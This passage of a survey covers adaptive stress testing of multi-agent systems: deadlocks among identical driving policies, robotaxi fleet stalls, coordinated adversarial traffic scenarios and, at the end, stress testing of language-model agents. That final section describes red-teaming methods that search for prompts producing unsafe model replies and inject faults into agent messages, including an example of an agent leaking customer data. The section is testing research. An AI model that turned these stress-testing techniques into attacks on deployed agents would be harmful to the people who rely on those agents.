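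Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems with up to about six cars on four road layouts. Roach is a learned policy, and OpenCDA is a rule-based system whose cars exchange messages. The table gives the average number of deadlocks per two-hour search, summed over the layouts. DoppelTest is the tool by Huai and colleagues.

| System in every car | Search | Flagged by the detector | Confirmed by a person |
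|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random scenes | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random scenes | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Counting only confirmed cases, which are a better measure than flagged ones, the new search found nearly nine times as many deadlocks as the best competing method on Roach, but only 1.7 times as many on OpenCDA. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the flagged cases that Roach cooperates better. Their search's confirmed totals for the two systems are almost equal, although results from random scenes also support their conclusion.

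The search doesn't account for how likely each arrangement is. Adaptive stress testing would rank deadlocks by the probability of their starting positions and arrival times, distinguishing a jam that needs six cars to arrive within half a second from one that happens every rush hour. Cheng and colleagues gave the cars perfect perception, as Huai and colleagues did.

*Drivora* (2026) is a testing platform that can run the same driving system in several cars. It produced a deadlock between three of them, but only as a demonstration. The industry engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, but thought they could matter more in large fleets.

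### Do copies coordinate better?

Copies have one advantage, which is that each can predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's place. Two copies that both give way to the car on the right, for example, always agree on who goes first at a crossroads. If half of all cars gave way to the right and half to the left, the two cars would have different rules in half of all meetings, and would then either both wait or both go.

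But prediction alone does not break a tie. If one copy goes because it predicts that the other will wait, the other goes for the same reason. A tie-breaking rule has to use some difference between the cars, and a rule that works for two can fail for more. If each car must yield to the one on its right, four cars that reach a crossroads together will all wait. The airliners broke ties using their transponder addresses, but three of them could still end up in a circular agreement.

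Copies may also receive different observations, for example when a parked lorry hides a cyclist from one of them. During a software update, a fleet may even run two versions at once.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenCDA, whose cars run the same software and communicate but still deadlocked. In one case, a car slowed to join a group behind another car, while that car slowed to avoid it, and neither got any further. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's rules work poorly in unfamiliar traffic and depend on the order in which the cars decide. They did not test mixed traffic, which might have done worse.

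The argument for identical policies is therefore sound where designers have built in a tie-breaking rule and tested it with realistic numbers of copies. But using identical policies does not protect against shared blind spots. A copy that misses a hazard will correctly predict that the other copy will drive on as if nothing were there.

### Teams that learned together

Agents that train as a team should be less prone to wrong assumptions about their partners, because they have already interacted with them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) also searched these teams for failures, in *Enhancing Multi-agent System Testing with Diversity-Guided Exploration and Adaptive Critical State Exploitation*, and wanted the failures to be varied as well as numerous. Their tool, MASTest, rewards variety in the behaviour of single agents and of the whole team, and changes agents' actions at critical moments.

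They tested it on Coop Navi, a cooperative navigation task, and on the computer game StarCraft II. The failures it found were on average 30 to 104 per cent further apart than the baselines' failures on Coop Navi, and 74 to 370 per cent on StarCraft II. It also found 71 to 300 per cent more failure patterns on Coop Navi and 50 to 500 per cent more on StarCraft II. Such percentages can come from small counts, since going from one pattern to six is a rise of 500 per cent. Changing an agent's action alters the system under test, so a resulting failure is relevant only if a fault or a disturbance could produce the same action in practice.

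Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for a different kind of failure, in which a team does well but shares its rewards unevenly. They use Jain's fairness index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$ and $N$ is the number of agents. The index is 1 if all rewards are equal and $1/N$ if one agent gets everything. In one of their tasks, three predators chase a prey and lose points for their distance from it. If they lose 10, 10 and 40 points, the index is 3,600/5,400, or about 0.67. A run fails if the index falls to a set threshold or below it.

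A genetic algorithm recombines and alters earlier runs. To avoid wasting simulations, it first ranks candidates by a trained predictor of unfairness and by how undecided the policy was between actions. It found on average 221 per cent more unfair runs than the strongest of four baselines, in tests on three tasks and two learning algorithms with 18,000 runs per search. One of the baselines, MASTest, searches for runs in which the team fails at its task, so the comparison favours the method built to find unfairness.

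### Controls

When a search finds a failure among copies of policy A, an engineer needs to know whether it happened because the policies were identical. The engineer can replace one copy with a different policy, B, and replay the scene. If the failure disappears, A may drive badly around copies of itself, or B may be the better driver. Testing B against itself distinguishes the two explanations, as these invented failure rates per 1,000 meetings show.

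| Pairing | A drives badly | Sameness causes the failures |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 50 | 50 |
| A with B | 30 | 5 |
| B with B | 10 | 50 |

As another control, the engineer keeps the same policy but breaks the symmetry by delaying one car by half a second or giving the copies different random numbers. If the deadlock then dissolves, it depends on close timing, and its probability follows from how often cars arrive that close together. The simulator also needs checking, because if it gives every copy the same random seed, policies that choose at random will make identical choices and the deadlocks may be artificial.

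To estimate how the problem will grow with the fleet, the engineer tests mixed populations, keeping the number of cars fixed and varying the share of copies. A population that is half copies has about a quarter as many failures as one made up entirely of copies if failures happen only between two copies, and about half as many if each copy fails on its own.

### Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

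On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

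According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their normal volume, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

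At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to San Francisco Chronicle reporting in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

A test of one car would have shown it stopping at the dark signal, perhaps asking for confirmation, and driving on. Waymo says asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. The failure came from the queue that formed when many cars asked at once. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. Cars hardly wait at 30 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a car making a new request waits 15 minutes.

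Waiting cars can also block one another. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. A graph of which car is waiting for which, like the one in the deadlock search, would show which cars to free first.

Two weeks earlier, two Waymos touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, and a third could not get past. No test of a single car could have produced this, though the reports do not show whether identical software was the cause.

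In Wuhan on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports no injuries. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) (roughly, "A hundred days since Apollo Go's breakdown in Wuhan"), blames a lost connection to the company's servers, which triggered each car's emergency rule to stop where it was. The police blamed a "system failure" without giving this explanation. If the commentary is right, cutting one test car's connection would have revealed that the car stops in a live lane, but not that a hundred cars could do so at once.

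Some failures that affect many cars in a fleet can be found by testing a single car. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. A test with one car on one flooded street would probably have been enough to find the weakness.

The failures during the power cut and, probably, the Wuhan stall came from a service that all the cars shared. Giving half the fleet different driving software would not have helped if both halves relied on the same remote staff or servers. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations.

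A fleet simulation can model a disruption to the shared service as a single disturbance, like the cloudburst that makes many drivers brake. The search applies the likelihood penalty for the power cut once, although every car reacts to it. A failure occurs when a set number of cars are stopped in traffic lanes. The model has to include the remote staff and their queue, which driving simulators normally leave out.

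Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests. The same simulation could test that fix, including cases where the mark is wrong and every car in the region therefore acts on the same mistake.

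## Whether coordinated adversaries find realistic failures

Most of the other methods steer the surrounding traffic towards a failure, unlike those in which every car runs the tested policy. A single search that controls several agents chooses all their actions together. It can make one car block the left lane, a second close up from behind and a third brake in front, all in the same second. Independent drivers or pilots could not coordinate like that, so the collision may result from the search's coordination of the traffic rather than from a weakness in the tested car.

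The usual reply is that the disturbance model assigns such coordination a low likelihood, because it multiplies the separate probabilities of independent agents' actions. Rare failures can still be worth knowing about. Suppose a crash happens only when three drivers each make a manoeuvre with probability 0.001 at the same moment of a junction crossing, which happens once in a billion crossings. A thousand robotaxis that each cross 500 junctions a day make about 180 million crossings a year, so the fleet would have this crash about once every five and a half years. If the disturbance model is right, real traffic also produces this apparent collusion by coincidence. But if several people stage a crash together, for example to claim insurance money, their actions are not independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities greatly underestimates the likelihood of the crash.

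### What coordination costs in each search

The reply works only if the search penalizes unlikely combinations of actions and the engineer checks how unlikely each failure is. With the reward that Lee and colleagues used for aircraft, almost any failure scores higher than any run without one, so a search of a very safe system may find only failures that need several unlikely actions. The engineer can set a cut-off from the expected exposure. For the robotaxi fleet, a relative log-likelihood of −19 corresponds to about one crossing in 180 million, or one a year. Failures much less likely than that can wait, unless many similar combinations would cause the same crash.

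Some rewards penalize simultaneous disturbances less than the product of the agents' probabilities would. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested cars at a crosswalk with a reward that subtracts the *Mahalanobis distance* of each disturbance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and its average. For a normal distribution, the log-density falls with half the square of that distance. For independent agents, the squared distances add up but the distances do not. If a single distance covers all the agents, each extra colluding agent therefore adds less to the penalty than it would alone, as this calculation shows for agents that each deviate by three standard deviations in the same step.

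| Agents deviating | Cost by Mahalanobis distance | Cost by log-density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 45.0 |

The distance also penalizes extreme moves too little. One move of six standard deviations gets the same penalty as six moves of one standard deviation each, although its log-density is 15 lower.

Other searches do not penalize unlikely disturbances. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, steered the eight vehicles nearest the tested car on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each vehicle had five options, which gives 390,625 joint disturbances per step. They left out the likelihood because drivers' actions depend on one another, and a joint probability model of their discrete choices may be infeasible to build. They trained a classifier on states that people had labelled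 as dangerous or safe, and rewarded the search for reaching dangerous ones. When the classifier's prediction was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

In one of two starting arrangements, this raised the median share of time steps in which the tested car responded improperly from 21 to 32 per cent. That figure measures the tested car's mistakes, not whether eight drivers would ever behave that way.

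The methods from earlier sections also differ on this point.

| Search | Cost of a coordinated act |
|---|---|
| Tree search over pilots' commands | the product of the pilots' probabilities |
| Dynamic programming for the five-car scene | the product, with probabilities picked by hand |
| One selected vehicle in natural traffic | each adjusted manoeuvre lowers the weight of the crash |
| Thirty aircraft on crossing routes | nothing, because the reward depends only on distance |
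| Adversaries trained to surround the car | negative, because forming a ring earns a reward |
| Population-level parameters | not applicable, because the search cannot time individual agents |

### Collusion by design

Some recent methods make agents collude. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded traffic and uses a model trained on crash knowledge to assign roles. One vehicle, the primary adversary, causes the conflict. Up to two support vehicles reduce the tested car's room to escape or change the timing, but must not hit anyone. Hard filters then remove scenes that break road rules, physical limits or the rule that only one adversary may collide.

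The attack succeeds in 92.6 per cent of scenes against a car that replays its recorded path, and in 92.4 per cent after the rule and physical filters. The single-collider filter guarantees that no crash has several colliders, which makes a crash much easier to explain, since one vehicle caused it and the others have named roles. But three drivers can pass the rule and physical filters while doing something that three strangers would almost never do together.

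*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to invent one dangerous agent, based on traffic regulations, driving-test questions and 14 common pre-crash situations. The method then picks the most influential background vehicles and adjusts their paths to crowd the tested car and block its view of the dangerous agent. A smoothness term limits abrupt movements, but the objective has no likelihood term. The background vehicles follow these paths as a script, so they do not react to the tested car.

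The tested policies crashed in 82.0 per cent of these scenes on average. The reported gain of 31.96 per cent is in percentage points, measured against the average of five earlier methods. The best of those methods reached 75.1 per cent.

Their illustration shows that some apparent coordination can easily happen by chance. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck while another vehicle blocks the car's view. Vehicles often block one another's view unintentionally, so a realistic disturbance model would penalize that part of the scene only slightly. It would penalize crowding the car from two sides at the critical moment much more heavily. A search without a likelihood term penalizes neither.

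### One reckless car in Hong Kong

Adversaries cannot collude when the search controls only one vehicle. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun searched over the steering and acceleration of one vehicle in simulated Hong Kong streets, while every other vehicle reacted according to a standard driver model. Their reward gives a bonus for collisions, with more for new kinds, and subtracts two sets of penalties. The first set covers harsh acceleration, sharp turns and drifting from the lane centre. The second measures how natural the driving is, using time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash.

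With the penalties, 85 per cent of searches over 2,000 runs produced a collision, compared with 75.6 per cent without them. Distinct collisions per run also rose, from 381 to 428. The search with penalties concentrated on hard braking, while the search without them spread its choices almost evenly over dangerous manoeuvres. This may explain the increase, since braking suddenly in dense traffic is probably one of the easiest ways to get hit.

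Li, Deng and Sun conclude that a search can become more realistic without finding fewer collisions, but their result supports only the narrower claim that these penalties do not make collisions harder to find. The penalties measure comfort and safety margins, not probability, so they do not show how often a Hong Kong driver would brake like that. The comparison of driving quality also covers only two versions of the search, both with the penalties. The better version scored −52 for longitudinal acceleration, where values nearer zero mean smoother driving, while the default driver model scored −7. However, the default driver scored worst on emergency braking, so at least one of the measures is a poor guide to natural driving.

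The vehicle that the search controls is also the reckless one, and no collisions occurred without its manoeuvres. The published totals don't separate collisions in which it drove into another vehicle from those in which a following car failed to stop. Only the second kind could reveal a weakness in the other drivers. To test a particular driving system, an engineer would install it in one of the other cars and count the collisions that the system could have avoided.

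### Keeping the collisions that are the tested car's fault

Zhang and colleagues argue that a driving system should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others, but they know of no method that fully defines the conditions it has to handle. The boundary between tolerable and unreasonable misbehaviour therefore stays vague. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules, gives engineers one way to draw it. For two cars in the same lane, the rules require a gap of at least

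$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1+\rho a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\,\right]_+ ,$$

where $v_1$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_2$ that of the car ahead. The car behind may accelerate by up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The subscript + means that a negative result counts as zero. A similar formula gives the sideways gap. When both gaps are too short, each car has to respond properly, usually by braking, and a car that does not is responsible for the crash.

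Whether a car is too close to the one ahead depends on the assumed response time. With $a = 1$, $b_{\min} = 6$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², a car at 20 metres per second behind one at 15 needs a gap of 43 metres for a response time of one second, 22 metres for 0.1 seconds and 19 metres for an instant response. A car 30 metres behind would be too close only under the first assumption.

Corso and colleagues showed why a likelihood term alone may not be enough to find realistic failures. In a crosswalk scene with two cars and two pedestrians, a search with the ordinary reward found 25 failures, all of the same type, in which a pedestrian walked up to the leading car after it had stopped well before the crosswalk. The Mahalanobis distance may have penalized such walking only lightly, but the definition of failure is also at fault, because it counted any close approach. People often pass close to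 stopped cars, so a search for the most likely "failure" should find these cases. Koren and colleagues had already planned tighter definitions of failure and more realistic pedestrian models after their own crosswalk tests.

In a separate experiment with one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the time. Without this condition, the most common type of collision was one where the car was not to blame, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. With it, the car responded improperly more than a quarter of the time in most failures. In one failure, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

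They also tried rewarding failures that differ from earlier ones. The 25 failures in the two-car scene then included four in which the leading car braked too little and six in which the second car followed it too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. Because the bonus for variety competes with the reward for likelihood, a large bonus can favour unlikely failures over likely ones.

In *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained 100 adversaries one after another. They rewarded each adversary for collisions in which the tested car broke the RSS rules and for differing from a stored set of 15 earlier scenarios. They penalized it for abrupt acceleration and for breaking traffic rules. They tested two driving systems in two scenarios, a left turn across traffic and a pedestrian crossing.

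The average share of time steps in which the car broke the rules rose from 1.79 to 3.55 per cent, and the share of accidents that revealed a weakness in the tested car rose by up to 16.33 per cent. The first gain is partly circular, because the reward increases with the same quantity that the comparison measures. One case at a left turn is more persuasive. The adversary had already begun to swerve away, but the tested car kept accelerating and braked only when the adversary was in its path.

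All of these tests used a single adversary, so they provide little evidence about collusion. Cai and colleagues note that strict limits on behaviour make it hard to train several adversaries. A crash can also be the tested car's fault without being plausible. For example, a car boxed in by three colluding drivers may respond half a second late and count as responsible, even though no real driver will ever face that situation. The filter can also discard realistic crashes that a careful human would have avoided, such as one with a pedestrian who crosses on red.

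A separate check is whether the crash was avoidable. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that methods which maximise the chance of a collision also produce unsolvable scenarios, and that training on these makes a driving policy worse in normal traffic. An engineer can test whether a crash was avoidable by replaying the other agents' moves and searching for actions that would have let the tested car escape. The search should change the car's actions only after the danger becomes visible, because almost any crash can be avoided with knowledge of the future.

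### Learned traffic models

An engineer can also judge plausibility with a traffic model learned from recordings. Such a model can assign a joint probability to all vehicles' movements, so it can represent the dependence between drivers that Du and Driggs-Campbell could not model. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) traces the approach to STRIVE, which adjusts other vehicles' paths to cause trouble while a learned model keeps those paths close to ordinary traffic. The paper also describes a recurring conflict, in which searching only for collisions produces unrealistic behaviour and enforcing strict realism weakens the attack.

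A learned model can be least reliable where the search depends on it most, because recordings contain very few near-collisions from which to estimate their likelihood. The search selects situations where the estimated likelihood of a collision is highest, and these include situations where the estimate is too high. *RCG* (2025) criticises two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL, for favouring closeness to a collision so strongly that their adversaries often behave unrealistically, even though both methods choose behaviour from small generative models. It bases its own adversaries on the structure of real crashes instead.

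Detecting collusion requires comparing the vehicles' paths with recordings as a group, because each path can look normal on its own. This takes far more data than comparing paths individually. If three manoeuvres each occur in 1 per cent of ten-second intervals and are independent, all three occur together in one interval in a million. A recording of 100,000 intervals, about 280 hours, would probably contain no example of the combination, so its absence from the recording would not prove collusion.

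### What experts made of the aircraft failures

Lee and colleagues used judgement to assess whether the failures they found were realistic. They considered many of the two-aircraft failures operationally very rare, along with all 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Rarity matters because making ACAS X act earlier to guard against sudden dives would also make it alert more pilots who are in no danger.

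The developers were nevertheless already working on the circular agreement between three airliners, which is also very rare. That failure came from the collision avoidance systems, not the pilots. Engineers can usefully sort failures with many agents by where the coordination comes from. If it comes from the systems under test, independent road users or pilots could trigger the failure by accident, but if it comes from the adversaries, the objection about collusion applies in full.

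The reviewers were the people who ran the search and the team building the product. They knew the system well but also had reason to regard its failures as rare. In a blind review, experts would see failures from the search mixed with recorded near misses, and would rate each agent's behaviour separately from the combination of behaviours.

### Starting positions that nothing leads to

A scenario can also be implausible from the start. In one run where only ACAS X failed, two aircraft started out flying away from each other but turning towards each other, and had a near mid-air collision 40 seconds later. Lee and colleagues could not tell how, or whether, the aircraft could have reached those positions. The path likelihood starts with the first disturbance, so it does not penalize an impossible starting position. The risk of such an error grows with each added agent, because the engineer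 has to choose another starting position.

The Hong Kong study avoids part of this problem by generating random traffic and running the simulator for a random number of steps before each search, so the starting scene is at least reachable under the simulator's own rules. *Adv-BMT* (2025) picks a collision as the last frame, uses a learned model to predict backwards how the adversary got there, and filters the result by rules. This gives the adversary a continuous path into the crash, though not necessarily one that a driver would choose.

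An engineer can check whether an aircraft encounter is realistic by starting it a minute earlier with the collision avoidance system running. If the system issues an advisory before the original starting time, the aircraft would probably never have reached their original starting positions.

### Evidence from outside the simulator

Crash records can show whether a search finds the kinds of failure that happen on real roads. Li, Deng and Sun used Hong Kong's injury records only to choose four accident-prone areas. A stronger test would run the search without some of the records, then compare the types of collision it ranks as likely with those in the unused records. Agreement would support the disturbance model, but disagreement would be harder to interpret because the records describe human drivers, and driving software may have weaknesses that humans lack.

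Liu and colleagues report that real-vehicle tests and a survey of human drivers confirmed that their scenarios were plausible and critical. Reproducing a failure on a track can show that the manoeuvres are physically possible and that the software's mistake is not an artefact of the simulator. It does not show that independent drivers would ever do the same, because in a track test the engineers tell the other drivers what to do and when.

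Checking the timing takes less work. The engineer replays the failure a few hundred times, delaying each adversary's manoeuvre by a random amount of up to a second. If the crash still happens in most replays, it doesn't need precise coordination. If it happens in only one in 500, the agents have to time their manoeuvres almost exactly, and the engineer should expect the crash to be correspondingly rare in traffic where nobody is directing them.

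## Stress testing populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, and repeats with the result. The action might be running code, searching the web or writing to another agent. Companies run these agents in groups, where one might plan a task, several do parts of it and another check the result. The agents affect one another through text and shared files instead of movement, so every part of adaptive stress testing needs a new version.

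### One planner and 240 prompts

So far, researchers have applied the method to one model at a time. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) let language models drive a car on a simulated motorway. At each step, the model reads a description of the surrounding cars and picks one of five actions, such as accelerating or merging left.

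The search freezes the scene at one moment and changes only the prompt. It can set a cautious or an aggressive driving style, leave out any of four kinds of sensor data (position, speed, acceleration and lane), add noise, shuffle the details or remove the worked examples. It must keep at least one kind of sensor data, so there are 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompts. For each new prompt, the search asks the model for five decisions.

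A tree search chooses the changes, with the reward

$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the prompt setting before the $k$-th change and $U$ measures how bad the five decisions are. Two versions of $U$ measure how much the decisions disagree. The third is the average driving reward with its sign reversed, so crashes score high. The rewards along a path add up to the value of $U$ for the final prompt, because the intermediate values cancel. The total therefore contains no likelihood term, and a prompt that needs seven changes beats one that needs a single change if its decisions are even slightly worse. Chakraborty and colleagues note that engineers could add a penalty for sensor failures that rarely happen.

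The researchers ran the tree search on Llama 3.2, Dolphin 3.0 and Qwen 3.0, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* also uses DeepSeek-R1, but only in a first study in which the researchers changed the prompts by hand, because the model was too slow for the tree search. The table gives the share of visited prompts for which the five decisions included at least three different actions.

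| Model | Full search (1,000 iterations) | Deep search (64 iterations) | Shallow search (100 iterations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.0 | 24% | 18% | 27% |

The two smaller searches visited only about 60 of the 240 prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that these searches find troublesome prompts efficiently, but the share of visited prompts that were troublesome was about the same as in the full search. Picking 60 prompts at random would also give about that share, so the table doesn't show that the reward steered the search towards uncertainty.

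Chakraborty and colleagues also used the finished trees to predict when a model would be uncertain in new scenes. The nine combinations of model and search scored between 45 and 88, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Each scene contained one language model, and the search did not control any other car. They leave adversarial agents that act over several steps to future work.

### Replaying a conversation

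A search has to return to the same situation many times. The aircraft tests did this by replaying seeds, and the Hong Kong traffic search did it by storing and restoring the simulator's state. For language-model agents, the simulator is a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment with its own files, tools and services. An engineer can restore the files from a saved copy, but the models' replies are harder to reproduce. A model samples its words at random, and the company hosting it may not let customers fix the random draws. Even with fixed draws, small rounding differences between computers can change a word, and the company may replace the model between tests.

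The simplest remedy is to log every model reply and tool output, then return the logged text during a replay instead of calling the model again. Chakraborty and colleagues stored the model's decisions for each prompt this way, so a repeated path always led to the same result. With a group of agents, an engineer could replay the log up to a chosen step, change one message, and call the models only from that point on.

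Replaying a log reproduces a failure exactly but does not show how often the failure happens. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one of every 20 replies to the same prompt. If the logged run contains the deletion, every replay will contain it too. To measure the rate, the engineer has to rerun the last steps many times with newly sampled replies. If the search is allowed to pick the worst of 20 replies, that reply is also a disturbance, and the path likelihood has to include its probability.

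*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to the agents can alter how the whole group behaves, and treats an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as a different agent. An update may therefore remove failures found in earlier tests and introduce new ones.

### What the search can change

Engineers who study faults in groups of agents have already identified many of the disturbances that a stress test could use. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, or delay a model's reply. *MA-Mesh* (2026) adds agents that stop mid-task and agents with corrupted prompts. *DeepStress* (2026) uses search results that are less trustworthy, relevant or factual than they should be. An adaptive stress test could also control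 everything one agent writes, as it controls an adversarial driver.

If each of 30 agents can have one of ten kinds of fault or none, there are $11^{30}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{31}$, possible joint disturbances per step. Allowing at most one fault per step across all agents reduces this to 301.

The effect of a fault depends heavily on when it occurs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 executions of 100 tasks and disturbed messages at three points: when an agent requests an action, when the result comes back, and when an agent hands its evidence to the one that checks or decides. In one group of tasks, agents working in sequence or in a hierarchy still succeeded in 35 to 76 per cent of runs when a result went missing, but never when the evidence did. A flat arrangement still succeeded in at least 94 per cent of runs without the evidence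 message, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to a second route for the evidence. A search that may inject only one or two faults should probably try the evidence handovers first.

### How likely is a message?

The disturbance model for a driver gives the probability that the driver brakes. The nearest equivalent for a message is the probability that a language model assigns to its text. *ASTPrompter* (2024) uses this idea to test a single model. It trains a second model to write prompts that lead to unsafe replies, and rewards it for prompts that are probable text.

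Text probability is a poor measure of how likely an event is. A tool that cuts off its output mid-sentence produces unlikely text, even if this happens in the network every day. "The backup has finished" is very likely text, even if agents almost never write it when it is false. Text probability also makes the search favour short messages. If each word has a probability of about 0.2, a 10-word message has a log-probability of −16 and a 200-word message −322. Averaging the log-probability over the words removes this bias, but the result is no longer the probability of an event.

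If another agent in the group writes the message, the right probability to use is, in principle, the one that the agent's model assigns to the text, given everything the agent has read. But the engineer can rarely get these probabilities from a hosted model, and would have to add them up over the thousands of ways to word a false claim about a backup. It is easier to sample the agent's reply 1,000 times and count the false claims.

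The other source is recorded frequency. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of tool faults on incidents in 1,774 code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Such records can show that timeouts are more common than malformed replies, but probably not what fraction of calls time out, because people don't report calls that worked. Rare events are also hard to rank from a company's own logs. If a kind of message never occurs in 10,000 logged messages, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

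These studies don't share a measure. An engineer could use logs to estimate the probability of a fault and repeated sampling to estimate what an agent then writes, but the two estimates would have very different errors. The output of an adaptive search can't replace these estimates, because the search concentrates its tests where failures are. *CART* (2026), which adapts its attacks on language models during testing, explicitly warns that the share of its tests in each category does not estimate how common each failure is in real use.

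### How close did the run come to failing?

Some failures in a group of agents are hard to detect even after they happen. Among the 8,335 failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign. Among those caused by a partly delivered message, 76.2 per cent did so, because the next agent accepted the incomplete evidence and carried on. The failure event in a stress test therefore has to be defined by the final result, such as a wrong total in an account, and not by an error message.

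Grading the runs that do not fail is harder. If the failure is an agent sending customer data to an outsider, a run in which it sends nothing has no distance in feet from one in which it does. An engineer has a few imperfect substitutes:

- Milestones can mark progress towards the failure. An agent opens the customer file, copies a record into a message, and a second agent drafts an email that contains it. This gives the search something to climb, but only along a route that the engineer has thought of.
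- Fresh replies from the last few steps of a run give the share of continuations that fail. This measure needs no guess about the route. With 20 continuations, though, it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from no risk, and it multiplies the cost.
- Disagreement between repeated decisions is what Chakraborty and colleagues used. It shows uncertainty, but a planner that accelerates into a stopped car five times out of five has a disagreement of zero.
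- *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) treats stress on a group of agents as a continuous variable and measures how far the observed stress departs from the expected stress. That could provide a graded score, although its purpose is to find out when a system might learn from stress.

The substitute also has to be large enough to affect the search. If a message's text probability contributes −322 to the reward, three milestones worth one point each have no effect.

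### What a search costs

If each agent makes one model call per step, a tree search with 1,000 iterations of 50 steps needs 150,000 calls for three agents and 1.5 million for 30. Messaging adds more computation. The next table assumes that every agent writes to every other agent at each step, that each message is 100 *tokens* long (the word fragments a model reads), and that each agent rereads all the messages it has received before it acts.

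| Agents | Model calls | Messages | Tokens of messages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 765 million |
| 30 | 1.5 million | 43.5 million | 111 billion |

Running ten times as many agents takes ten times as many model calls but 145 times as much input text. Using summaries and limiting which agents can write to each other would reduce the amount of input text.

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that 24,000 replies could cost 100 dollars or more. At 100 dollars, 1,000 runs of 50 steps would cost about 600 dollars with three agents and about 6,000 with 30, not counting the extra cost of long prompts. Time may be the tighter limit. If a step takes five seconds, a 50-step run takes about four minutes, and 1,000 runs one after another take almost three days.

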